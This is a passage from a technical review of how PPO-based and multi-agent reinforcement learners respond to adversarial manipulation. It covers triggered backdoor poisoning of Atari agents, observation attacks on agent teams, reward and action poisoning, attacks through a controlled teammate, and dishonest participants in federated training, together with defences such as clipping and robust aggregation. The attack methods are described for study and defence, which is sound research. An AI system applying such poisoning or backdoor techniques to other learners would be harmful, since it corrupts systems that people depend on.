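In *Seaquest*, a submarine game with 18 actions, unpoisoned agents in the target situation chose the up-right-fire action 72 per cent of the time. Foley and colleagues poisoned 25 per cent of the training data, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the averages over ten models for each chosen action.

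| Action the attacker chose | Probability in the target situation | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 92.5% | 948 |
| Down | 65.6% | 858 |
| Up and right | 88.0% | 2,139 |
| Down and left | 85.3% | 842 |

Unpoisoned agents scored 1,696, so three of the four attacks roughly halved the score, which might attract attention. In the simpler game *Breakout*, the researchers poisoned only 5 per cent of the data and used a faint pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen as the trigger. When the lines appeared, the agents took the attacker's chosen action 97 to 99.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, they played almost as well as before.

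These attacks alter training data that already exists, so the ratios may start away from 1, and clipping may have discarded some poisoned samples, but evidently not enough. The attack depends on access to the agent's weights. Alterations designed for one *Breakout* agent failed to produce the chosen action in another, even when all of the training data was poisoned.

### Teams that receive false observations

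One agent's false observation can stop agents whose own observations are correct. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studies four agents that must reach separate goals on an 8×8 grid with obstacles. Each agent sees a 5×5 window around itself, and all four share one PPO policy, so the same false input produces the same mistake in any of them. An agent that turns the wrong way can block a corridor and hold up the others.

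Ahmed tested the trained policies in 21 settings, including random sensor noise and deliberate attacks of various strengths, with 30 episodes in each. The figures are the percentages of agents that reached their goals.

| Training method | True observations | Average of the 21 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with extra smoothing | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

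Adv-PPO collects its data with true observations, then perturbs the observations in 30 per cent of each minibatch, after the actions have been chosen. It recomputes the old policy's probabilities on the perturbed observations to keep the ratios from becoming extreme. It also adds the SA-PPO penalty and a second penalty for reacting to small random changes, and selects the final policy by its performance under attack.

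The attacker in training is a frozen copy of the ordinary PPO policy. In early experiments the attacker changed along with the learner, and the policy soon lost nearly all its randomness. The extra smoothing is a small update after each PPO step that trains the policy to keep the same preferred action when its input is noisy. Clipping does not restrain this update, and giving the update too much weight also destroyed the policy's randomness.

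The rise from 2.5 to 59.2 per cent probably overstates the typical benefit. Each figure is the worst of 21 settings, and with four agents and 30 episodes, 2.5 per cent is three agents out of 120. Ahmed attributes the 2.5 per cent to an attack that changes the input in a single step, with a budget of 0.20. Yet a stronger kind of attack, with ten smaller steps and five attempts per episode, left plain PPO at 72.5 per cent and Adv-PPO at 79.2 per cent with the same budget. The gain was clearer with a budget of 0.30, from 42.5 to 68.3 per cent. PPO and Adv-PPO were also trained only once each.

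An attacker can do damage with much less information. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) attacked trained teams, mostly MAPPO, on 22 tasks, including food collection, warehouse robots and StarCraft battles. Their attacker cannot see the agents' actions, rewards or weights, and tries to make teammates disagree about their surroundings, for example about which enemy is weakest.

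In the first version, the attacker can read the observations. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then alters the observations so as to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The second version cannot read anything. It adds a fixed pattern of equal positive and negative changes to each agent's input and chooses the patterns to be perpendicular to one another. For four agents with four inputs each, the signs could be

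| Agent | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | + | − |
| 3 | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + |

The researchers compared both versions with a better-informed attacker that also records the agents' actions and trains an imitation of their policy. On six of the ten food-collection tasks, one or both versions did at least as much damage as that attacker. On two StarCraft tasks, the version that reads observations did nearly as much damage as an attacker with full access to the policy. The version that cannot read them did little more damage than random noise on three of the six StarCraft tasks. Observations from as few as 1,000 steps were enough to train the prediction network.

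The attack that reads observations stayed effective when it altered the inputs of at least half the agents. Some teams finished their tasks but took longer, and episodes in one food-collection task lengthened by 286 per cent at the largest budget. At small budgets the effect was uneven, and a few episodes became slightly shorter.

Andam and colleagues also attacked teams trained with QMIX, a method based on Q-learning that has no ratio clipping. On food collection, the attacks damaged QMIX and MAPPO almost equally. On StarCraft, QMIX suffered more at larger attack budgets, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of clipping either.

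All these attacks on teams happen after training. Andam and colleagues list eight earlier attacks on teams. Four of them act during training, and only one of those four, by Haibin Zheng and colleagues (2023), alters observations.

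## Teams of PPO learners: changing teammates and poisoned team rewards

An agent's data can be misleading during team training even if every sensor works and nobody tampers with the data, because its teammates are also learning and each batch records how they behaved before their latest update. Clipping helps considerably with these changes in teammates' behavior, but the experiments showing this all used correct rewards.

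### How honest data go out of date

Suppose two robots share the warehouse. The first robot earns 8 in the side aisle if the aisle is free and 4 if the second robot is in the way, while it always earns 6 in the main aisle. If the second robot uses the side aisle with probability p, the first robot earns 8 − 4p there on average, so the side aisle is better when p is below 0.5.

At p = 0.4 the side aisle returns 6.4, and the first robot correctly learns from its batch to favour it. But the second robot updates its policy at the same time. If that update raises p to 0.8, the side aisle returns only 4.8 when the first robot acts on what it learned, so it is no longer the better choice, even though all the recorded rewards were accurate.

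Clipping the second robot's ratio limits this error. If the ratio stays within a clip range of 0.2, p can rise only to 0.48, the side aisle still returns 6.08, and the first robot's conclusion holds. The batch overstates the aisle's return by at most 1.6ε, which is 0.32 at ε = 0.2 and 0.08 at ε = 0.05. The next batch reflects the second robot's new behaviour, so the error does not build up.

Smaller policy steps don't correct a false reward. If a faulty sensor records every trip through the side aisle as 3 worse than it was, the error is 3 at any clip range, and the next batch repeats it. Smaller steps do make correctly recorded data more accurate, because the environment changes less between measurements.

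*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) splits the change in an agent's surroundings into the part caused by its own update and the part caused by its teammates' updates. TRPO's proof of improvement accounts only for the agent's own update, so it doesn't cover IPPO or MAPPO.

### Clipping on StarCraft teams

Most of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy.

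Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO on these battles with ε = 0.2, then tested it on six maps with parts removed. Without policy clipping or value clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six. Policy clipping was essential, and adding value clipping helped on some maps.

On StarCraft, lowering the learning rate of the unclipped learner did not reproduce the gains from clipping, which suggests that clipping does more there than slow the policy down. On two of the three simulated robots that Engstrom and colleagues tested, a smaller learning rate largely matched the gains from clipping.

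Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping suppresses updates that would be catastrophic while teammates are changing. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because every version of the learner trained among changing teammates. A direct test would compare the same clip ranges while keeping the teammates' policies fixed.

Ellis, Sun and Whiteson, in *Investigating Ratio Clipping in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how ratio clipping affects the critic. In their main task, four predators must surround a randomly moving prey on a 4×4 grid. The team loses 0.1 at each step and earns 1 for a catch. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with three advantage estimators, with and without ratio clipping. The clipped learners did better with all three estimators, although most final policies were about equally good. Their critics were also less biased, possibly because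 returns are easier to predict when policies change slowly.

They support this with a theorem for N agents, episodes of T steps and rewards between 0 and 1. If the KL divergence between each agent's old and new policy is at most δ, no state's value changes by more than

(T + 1) × √( 2δ(T + 1)N )

The bound is informative only if δ is below 1 / (2N(T + 1)). For four agents and 50 steps that is about 0.0025, far below the limit of 0.07 that Engstrom and colleagues set for TRPO on a humanoid robot. The theorem also concerns true values, whereas a false reward can shift the critic's targets by an amount limited only by the reward's size, even if no policy changes.

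### MAPPO's clip range and epochs

Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO and IPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most StarCraft maps. The table compares median win rates (%) from the two studies on three difficult maps. The first study took its MAPPO figures from another group's published results.

| Map | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt | MAPPO, Schroeder de Witt | IPPO, Yu | MAPPO, Yu | QMIX, Yu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
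| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concluded that giving the critic access to the full state hurt performance. In the later study, MAPPO won every battle on the map where it had won none in theirs, so the earlier gap probably came from the implementation. IPPO and MAPPO can still differ on other tasks. In the card game Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, IPPO scored 24.0 and MAPPO 23.9 with two players, but with five players IPPO scored 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0.

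Yu and colleagues also varied the settings that control how far MAPPO moves in each iteration:

- **Clip range.** They tried values from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.05, learning was slower on several maps, but the final win rates were consistently high and varied less between runs. Values of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. They recommend keeping ε below 0.2.
- **Epochs.** With 15 epochs, MAPPO consistently learned a poor policy on the StarCraft maps they tested, while 5 or 10 worked well. On two easy tasks in another environment, 15 epochs gave the same final result and sometimes reached it sooner. They recommend at most 10 epochs on difficult tasks and 15 on easy ones.
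- **Minibatches.** Splitting the batch into four made MAPPO fail on all the selected maps. Leaving it whole gave the best result on 22 of 23.

A team of PPO learners that trains for ten epochs on an undivided batch takes only ten gradient steps on it, while PPO for a single robot may take 320. Clipping cannot act on the first step, so a larger share of the team's update happens without it.

Like Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, Yu and colleagues hypothesize that smaller updates help by limiting how much teammates change. Overuse of each batch is a competing explanation, because extra epochs also hurt unclipped PPO when Garg and colleagues trained single robots. The clip-range test doesn't isolate the effect of ratio clipping, because it also changed the critic's clip range.

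IPPO did well at ε = 0.2, just outside the recommended range. However, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used a single epoch on 12 of the 17 maps in their table of settings, which also limits how much the policy changes in each update.

### Small changes add up across a team

A team's joint ratio is the probability of all the agents' recorded actions under the new policies, divided by their probability under the old ones. If the agents act independently, it is the product of their separate ratios. The table shows the joint ratio when every agent's ratio is at the upper edge of its band. The last column gives the ε each agent would need to keep the joint ratio at 1.2.

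| Agents | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε for a joint ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.61 | 1.28 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 2.59 | 1.63 | 0.018 |
| 27 | 137 | 13.1 | 3.73 | 0.007 |

Sun and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this accumulation. For any agent in a team of N, the improvement in its return is at least

( G − 2NγAₘₐₓα / (1 − γ) ) / (1 − γ)

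G is the sum of the estimated gains from all the agents' updates, and Aₘₐₓ is the largest possible advantage. α is the sum of how far each agent's policy has moved, measured by total variation distance and averaged over states. Sun and colleagues also prove that if an agent's ratio stays between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, its distance is at most ε. If all N agents use the same ε, α can therefore reach Nε, and the penalty grows with N². They propose giving each agent 1/N of a fixed total, so that ten agents with a total of 0.2 would get 0.02 each.

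The team bound doesn't guarantee steady improvement at the usual discount factors, although they present it as a guarantee for small enough updates. The gain G cannot exceed 2Aₘₐₓα, so with five agents and γ = 0.99 the penalty is 495 times the largest possible gain. Smaller steps shrink both in the same proportion. In TRPO's bound for one agent, the penalty shrinks faster than the gain, so the gain can exceed the penalty when the step is small enough. The team bound explains why the clip range should depend on the number of agents, but it doesn't prove that IPPO or MAPPO improves.

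Measurements support the practical advice. Sun and colleagues recorded how far each policy moved on a StarCraft map with five agents during the first round of updates, which they extended to 100 epochs. With ε = 0.1, all the average distances were below 0.2, and with larger clip ranges, more of them exceeded 0.3. Without clipping, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8, so some agents had moved most of their probability to different actions.

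Even so, the ratios went outside the band. They could exceed 1.2 at ε = 0.1 and reached 1.6 at ε = 0.3, and the range widened with each epoch. The figures in the table of joint ratios are therefore not strict upper limits.

When ε was 0.1 for every agent, the sum of the distances grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. This value gave the best returns on four maps, while learners with ε = 0.5 or 1 soon stopped improving, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. For teams that large, Sun and colleagues suggest values such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. With ε = 0.01, updates in teams of five and eight agents were too small to improve the policy effectively.

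### Clipping the joint ratio

*Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2021) proposes clipping the joint ratio, which is the product of all the agents' ratios. In its method, CoPPO, each agent's objective contains this product and the agent's own advantage, so the agent can take account of how far its teammates' policies have already changed.

The product is noisy, though. Suppose each teammate's ratio is independently 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.04. The product of n such ratios then has variance 1.04ⁿ − 1, which is 0.17 for four teammates, 0.42 for nine and 1.77 for 26. Teammates whose policies change quickly can also use up the whole clipping range and leave an agent no room to learn.

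CoPPO therefore clips twice. It first clips the product of the teammates' ratios, to between 0.9 and 1.1 in the StarCraft experiments. It then multiplies the result by the agent's own ratio and clips that to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the agent can raise its own ratio to at least 1.2/1.1 ≈ 1.09 before its gradient becomes zero, however much its teammates' policies have changed.

Wu and colleagues compared this with clipping each teammate's ratio separately before multiplying. Joint clipping performed better, and on one map they examined more closely, the product and the gradients were more stable. Even the separate version multiplied the ratios together, whereas in IPPO and MAPPO an agent's objective contains only its own ratio.

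Sun and colleagues compared joint clipping with IPPO's form of clipping on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. Joint clipping did better at ε = 0.1, and its lead was larger at ε = 0.5. Some of this advantage may come from smaller steps, because they used the same ε for both methods, which limits the team's total change more tightly under joint clipping. For ten agents to keep their joint ratio within 1.1, each agent's own ratio could rise by only about 1 per cent on average. Joint clipping also lets one agent change its policy more when the others keep theirs fixed, and Sun and colleagues suspect that dividing the allowed change evenly among agents is not the best approach.

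CoPPO also changes how a teammate's mistake affects what the other agents learn. Wu and colleagues tested this in a game with four agents and nine actions. The team earns 50 if all four choose the same action, −50 if exactly three do, and −40 otherwise. If three agents have settled on an action and the fourth tries something else, the three are penalized for a sensible choice, so the correct team reward affects them much as a false one would.

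Suppose the three agents begin to abandon their action, and each ratio falls to 0.9. In each agent's objective, the product of the other two ratios is 0.81, which the inner clip raises to 0.9. This factor multiplies the negative advantage, so each agent's push away from the action weakens as the others move. Over 100 runs of this game, CoPPO earned the highest average reward of the four methods, which included MAPPO.

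### One false team reward

The same accumulation makes a false team reward dangerous. Suppose ten warehouse robots have each learned to do their part of a shared plan with probability 0.95, so the whole team follows it 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent of the time. If a large false team penalty then outweighs the correct rewards for every robot's action in that situation, separate clipping at ε = 0.2 lets each probability fall to 0.76 in one iteration, and the chance that all ten follow the plan drops to about 6 per cent. If the joint ratio were clipped at 0.8 instead, that chance would fall only to about 48 per cent. These figures assume that the ratios stop at the clipping limit.

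The damage from a single batch is reversible. If the next batch is clean, each robot can return to 0.91 in one iteration and to 0.95 in the next.

If a false reward for a bad joint action persists, joint clipping delays the team from learning that action but does not prevent it. Suppose each of ten robots starts with a probability of 0.5 of playing its part, so all ten do so about once in a thousand attempts. For the joint action to happen half the time, each probability has to reach 0.93. This takes at least 4 iterations under separate clipping and at least 35 under joint clipping, because the joint probability must grow by a factor of 512 and can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 per iteration. The team would need just as long to learn a good joint action of the same kind.

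Adding robots does not reduce the share of the batch that a false team reward affects, because all the robots receive the same reward at each time step. With ten robots and 1,024 time steps, a batch holds 10,240 samples but only 1,024 different team rewards. A false reward late in a long trip puts 95 per cent of its error on 50 time steps. All ten robots have samples from those steps, so the error affects 500 samples, or 5 per cent of the batch. If each robot had its own reward and only one of these were false, the error would affect 50 samples, or 0.5 per cent.

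Advantage normalisation also limits the error less. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues normalise once over the whole batch because they found that normalising each minibatch worked worse on clean team data. In a batch of 10,240, a single huge advantage can reach a normalised size of about 101. If ten robots have the same huge advantage at one time step, each can reach 32, for a total of 320. Normalising over the whole batch therefore gives a false team reward more weight than normalising each minibatch would.

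### Attacks on the rewards and actions of a team

*Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025) studies false rewards in cooperative teams, including a dispatcher for a fleet of shared taxis. The attacker can alter a fraction of the rewards during training but sees neither the policy's weights nor the other agents' observations.

They report a threshold below which performance falls by an amount that looks like ordinary training noise, and above which the policy visibly collapses. They found larger teams easier to attack, which they attribute to the shared value function spreading each alteration across more updates. The dispatcher learned to favour unprofitable areas, and audits of individual trips did not reveal the problem.

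The direction of the team-size effect fits the arithmetic for one false team reward. However, the project page for this short conference report includes neither figures for the threshold nor the name of the learning algorithm. The result is therefore a reason to test IPPO and MAPPO under poisoning, but it doesn't show how they respond.

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove theorems for games with finitely many states and actions, where each agent may have its own reward. Their attacker sits between the agents and the environment and wants every agent to follow a chosen target policy. It can alter rewards, swap an agent's action for another before the environment receives it, or do both. They measure the attack by adding the number of swapped actions to the total size of the reward changes.

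Action swapping hasn't appeared in the earlier attacks on PPO. Suppose a robot chooses the side aisle, and the attacker sends it down the main aisle. The robot then records the side aisle with a return of 6. The stored observation and probability are correct, so the ratio starts at 1, and clipping treats the sample like any other.

Liu and Lai call an attack efficient and successful if both the amount it alters and the number of times agents depart from the target become negligible as a share of all steps. They prove that in some games an attacker who alters only rewards or only actions cannot achieve this, even with full knowledge of the game, at least if the alterations follow a fixed rule based on the current state and actions. An attacker who alters both can achieve it without knowing the game or the agents' algorithm, provided the agents have sublinear regret. Regret is how much more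 reward an agent would have earned by playing the best fixed policy from the start, and it is sublinear if its average per episode shrinks towards zero.

Low regret, normally a reason to trust a learner, helps the attacker here because an agent that reliably finds the best response to its rewards will also do so when the rewards are false. The theorem doesn't directly cover clipped PPO, which has no such regret guarantee in general. In both the theorem and the attacks on single learners by Xu and colleagues, the attacker needs less corruption as training goes on.

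### Attacks through a teammate's behaviour

An attacker can also mislead an agent without tampering with its rewards, observations or actions. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one agent while the other, the victim, is learning. The attacker tries to get the victim to learn a chosen policy while changing the first agent's normal behaviour as little as possible.

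A one-step game illustrates the idea. The first agent plays a or b, and the victim plays a, b or nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the first agent, 0 for a mismatch, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. Normally the first agent always plays a, so the victim learns to play a.

Suppose doing nothing earns 0.6. If the first agent starts choosing a or b with equal probability, trying to match it earns only 0.5 on average, so doing nothing becomes the best choice. If doing nothing earned 0.4, the first agent could not make it the best choice, whatever it did, because at least one of a and b always earns 0.5 or more. An attacker who could alter the victim's rewards could always make doing nothing the best choice by raising its reward above 1.

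An attacker who controls a teammate therefore has less power than one who controls the rewards. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack through a teammate can succeed is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large game.

These attacks are harder to detect because the victim's records are accurate. Clipping still slows the victim's response, so the attacker has to keep up the unusual behaviour for longer. But the victim is choosing the best response to its teammate, so a correct critic or a more accurate advantage estimate would not change the result.

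Limits on the team's joint change also assume that every member follows them. If nine robots each change their policies by a total variation distance of at most 0.1, they add at most 0.9 to α in Sun and colleagues' bound. A tenth robot that an attacker controls can replace its whole policy in one update and add 1. The other robots' clip ranges don't limit that change.

### Settings that helped trained teams

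The largest study of robustness in cooperative teams, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), tests a different situation. It reports 82,620 experiments with MAPPO, the related HAPPO, and MADDPG, which has no ratio clipping. The 18 tasks involved robot hands, groups of small drones, traffic signals and power grids.

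They trained the teams under normal conditions, then fixed the policies and disturbed the observations, the actions or the environment. Robustness was how well a team performed during a disturbance, and resilience was how well it recovered afterwards. Since the disturbances came after training, they could not corrupt a PPO update.

Teams that cooperated better under normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances better, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe. Resistance to one kind of disturbance did not predict resistance to another. A team could cope with disturbed actions but fail with false observations, or cope with a small error in every agent's input but fail when a single agent had a large one. Poisoned rewards are a further departure from normal conditions, so success with honestly changing teammates is weak evidence that a team would resist them.

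Li and colleagues varied 15 settings, one at a time. The clip range was not among them, but several others matter to PPO's response to corrupted data:

| Setting | Result after training | Likely effect if the team reward is false during training |
|---|---|---|
| Critic learns faster than the actor | Helped | The critic absorbs the error sooner, but also recovers sooner |
| Larger entropy bonus | Helped MAPPO and HAPPO | Agents keep trying alternatives, which speeds recovery |
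| Generalised advantage estimation switched off | Helped on average | The error may spread over more actions |
| PopArt switched off | Helped on average | An outlier no longer changes the scale of the critic's targets |

The last column is inferred from how PPO works, since the study did not poison any rewards. The third row shows that the two kinds of robustness can conflict. A program that uses the full discounted return instead of generalised advantage estimation behaves like λ = 1, and one false reward can then add about six times as much false advantage to a long trip as it would at λ = 0.95.

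Li and colleagues suspect that advantage estimation did badly because rewards in their tasks were sparse and variable. It still helped on simulated robot teams and made little difference on StarCraft. The PopArt result differs from that of Yu and colleagues, who found that value normalisation never hurt MAPPO in the environments they tested.

Saving the best model from training instead of the last one also helped. Li and colleagues call this early stopping, but in PPO that term means ending the epochs early. They chose the model by its combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, so a user would have to know in advance which disturbances to test. If the team's rewards were poisoned, the user would also need a source of true rewards to score the models.

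With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 53 per cent on average, robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the settings by their scores on the same three measures. The settings also improved a separate training method designed for robustness, which suggests that selection doesn't explain all of the gains.

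Sharing one network among all the agents lowered all three scores on average, though it could help when the agents were identical. Separate networks would also keep one agent's false observations out of its teammates' policies, but a false team reward would still affect every agent.

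## Federated and decentralised training with dishonest participants

In a federation, a dishonest participant can bypass PPO and its clip range by editing its model before sending it to the server. This gives the participant direct control over the server's average. If three honest participants send 0.12 for some weight and the attacker wants an average of −1, it sends −4.36.

### Many local steps in each round

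A participant that runs PPO correctly on false rewards has less freedom, but more than one might expect from its clip range. Participants usually take many local steps between averages to reduce communication. In the PPO federation of Ma and colleagues, each participant takes 50 steps per round and computes ρ relative to its own policy from the previous step. The clip range therefore restrains each local step but not the round as a whole.

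Suppose four participants share a policy that chooses between two actions and gives the bad one a probability of 0.01. As in the earlier two-action example, a single number θ sets this probability, and it starts at −4.6. A fault makes the bad action look good to one participant. If its ratios stay within a clip range of 0.2, it can raise the probability to 0.99 in 26 local steps, which moves θ to 4.6. The other three keep θ at −4.6, so the average is −2.3. This gives the bad action a probability of 0.09, about nine times its value before the round. With a single local step per round, the probability would rise by less than 5 per cent of its starting value.

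In the next round, the honest participants can return to 0.01 in ten local steps, but the faulty one is back at 0.99 by the end, and the average is 0.09 again. Halving the clip range to 0.1 doesn't change this, because the faulty participant can still go from 0.01 to 0.99 in 49 local steps. At 0.05 it would need 95 steps, so the clip range would start to matter.

### One attacker among three or four PPO learners

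Ma and colleagues measured what one poisoned participant does to a small federation. Their attacker falsifies only that participant's rewards, and PPO turns them into an update. In each local step:

1. The agent acts and records its true rewards.
2. The attacker works out how PPO's objective depends on each reward. It uses a private critic, which it trains on the true rewards and never sends to the server.
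3. It changes the rewards in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The vector of changes has a length of 1, the attack budget.
4. The agent updates its actor and a second, public critic on the false rewards.

At the end of the round, the dishonest participant sends its actor and public critic to the server. The honest participants therefore start the next round with an averaged critic that has partly learned from false rewards.

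Training lasted 200 rounds, and the researchers tested the server's policy for 100 episodes after each one. The PPO federations had three participants on the InvertedPendulum task and four on the others. When one participant was an attacker, these federations earned much less reward than clean federations of the same size. The attack did less damage to federations that used plain policy gradient, with a clear effect on CartPole but only a slight one on InvertedPendulum. For plain policy gradient, the paper shows only the largest federation that the attacker successfully poisoned on each task, so those results provide little evidence about how often the attack fails.

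The researchers also tried random corruption, which subtracts a random amount between 0 and 1 from each reward. It had little effect on PPO, which they attribute to the honest agents overwhelming a weak attack. But over 300 rewards, the most that one local step normally collects, the random changes would have a length of about 10, compared with 1 for the deliberate attack. Random subtraction takes a similar amount from good and bad behaviour, which is why uniform corruption also failed against single learners.

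The paper's formulas don't fully explain why the deliberate attack did so much better. When every ratio is 1 and advantages aren't normalised, PPO's objective is the mean advantage, which depends about equally on every reward. The attack would then subtract about 0.06 from each of 300 rewards, which is even milder than the random version. The damage probably depends on implementation details that the formulas leave out.

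Ma and colleagues attribute PPO's greater vulnerability to its critic, which makes the updates less noisy and so makes the poisoning more effective. But the comparison is confounded, because the attacker corrupts both the shared policy and the shared critic in PPO, while plain policy gradient has no critic to corrupt. The result therefore can't show whether clipping helped or hurt.

Another version of the attack used a single critic, which both chose the alterations and learned from the false rewards. This version was weaker, so the private critic adds to the attack's strength. But both versions sent a poisoned critic to the server. An experiment would have to average only the actors to separate the harm done through the actor from the harm done through the critic.

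A theorem in the paper shows that poisoning with a small enough budget strictly lowers the federation's objective if the poisoned update works against that objective. The theorem covers one poisoned participant taking one local step, so it doesn't apply to rounds of 50 local steps. The tests of federation size used only plain policy gradient. With a budget of 100, one attacker could poison a federation of at least 100 participants. With a budget of 1 on CartPole, a fixed proportion of attackers was enough to poison the federation at every size from 4 to 100.

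### Weighting participants by performance

The same paper proposes a defence in which the server runs each submitted policy for a few episodes and weights it by its average reward divided by the sum of all the averages. If three policies average 100 and the fourth averages 20, the fourth gets a weight of 0.06 instead of 0.25.

To do this, the server needs its own copy of the environment, with true rewards. The formula also fails when rewards can be negative. For average rewards of 50, 50 and −20, the weights are 0.63, 0.63 and −0.25, so the server would move away from the third policy instead of ignoring it. The scores depend only on the actors, so a poisoned critic would get full weight if it were sent with a good actor.

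Ma and colleagues tested this defence on federations of two agents with plain policy gradient and a low budget. The defence recovered part of the lost reward, but a significant gap to clean training remained, and the system was still vulnerable on HalfCheetah, a more complex running task. They did not test it on PPO.

### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme submissions cannot move far. Garg and colleagues used the same idea inside a single learner by taking a median over blocks of samples. The table applies the common rules to the earlier example, in which four participants submit 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 10.

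| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages everything | 2.59 |
| Median | Takes the middle of the values for each weight | 0.125 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | 0.125 |
| Norm limit | Shrinks any submission longer than a limit, here 0.2, then averages | 0.14 |
| Distance test | Discards submissions far from most of the others, then averages | 0.12 |

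All four alternatives handle the submitted value of 10, but none of them stops a dishonest participant that sends 0.10. How much harm such a participant can do by staying close to the others depends on how widely the honest submissions are spread.

*Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that requires the distance between an aggregation rule's output and the average of the honest submissions to be at most c times the largest distance between any two honest submissions. The next table gives the values of c from the paper's formulas for ten participants and a network of thousands of weights. Krum selects the one submission that lies closest to its neighbours. Minimum-diameter averaging selects the most tightly grouped set of as many submissions as there are honest participants, and averages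 them.

| Rule | c, none dishonest | c, one dishonest | c, three dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0.67 | 2.27 |
| Median of each weight | 3.16 | 3.33 | 3.78 |
| Krum | 2 | 2.06 | 2.32 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 2.01 | 2.11 |

The last three rules have a drawback even when every participant is honest, because they don't reduce to the average. Minimum-diameter averaging has the best values but is impractical for large federations, since finding the tightest group is NP-hard.

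Clipping can help indirectly. Honest PPO learners that take 50 local steps on their own data can end up far apart, which makes a dishonest submission harder to detect. A narrower clip range or fewer local steps should keep honest submissions closer together, and so reduce how far an attacker can deviate without being detected. None of the studies in this section measured this effect.

### Guarantees against a dishonest minority

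*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedPG-BR, the first fault-tolerant federated reinforcement learning method with a convergence proof. Each participant collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy and sends the server a gradient instead of a trained network. The proof assumes that a gradient from a single trajectory is never more than σ from the true gradient, so two honest gradients are never more than 2σ apart. The server finds the gradients within 2σ of more than half of the others, picks the one nearest their average, and discards every gradient more than 2σ from the one it picked. Any dishonest gradient that remains is at most 3σ from the true gradient.

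Before this test, the server tries a stricter one. Averages over many trips are less noisy, so honest gradients are very likely to lie closer together. With ten participants and 100 trips each, the stricter threshold is about half as wide. The server falls back on 2σ only if the stricter test leaves too few participants.

If fewer than half of the n participants are Byzantine, the method reaches a point where the gradient is small. The number of trips each participant needs is proportional to

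n^(−2/3) + f^(4/3)

where f is the Byzantine fraction. With ten participants and f = 0.3 this is 0.42, compared with 0.22 if all were honest. More participants reduce only the first term.

In the tests, three of ten participants sent random vectors, acted at random, or sent their true gradient multiplied by −2.5. On HalfCheetah, these attacks made two ordinary federated methods perform worse than a single agent training alone, and random actions stopped them from learning. FedPG-BR did about as well under these attacks as it did with ten honest participants. It did only slightly worse when the attackers knew its filter and sent gradients about 3σ from their estimate of the true gradient.

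FedPG-BR uses policy gradient with variance reduction, which reuses earlier gradients to make the current one less noisy. Fan and colleagues say their framework is restricted to such methods because its filter depends on low noise. PPO fits the framework poorly because its gradients are heavy-tailed even in ordinary training. A σ that covered every honest sample would be very large, and a filter that wide would let large false gradients through.

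Ganesh and colleagues later removed some of these assumptions. They object that one of Fan and colleagues' conditions can't be checked in practice, and that the server has to gather its own experience, which may breach privacy. Their method also uses variance-reduced policy gradient, but the server only aggregates. They prove that it approaches the best possible return, up to an error that depends on how well the policy network can represent good behaviour. With the trimmed mean, the number of trajectories each participant needs is proportional to 1/n + f², where n is the number of participants and f is the dishonest fraction, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the size of the network. At f = 0.3, f² is 0.09, so going from 10 participants to 100 reduces the total only from 0.19 to 0.10.

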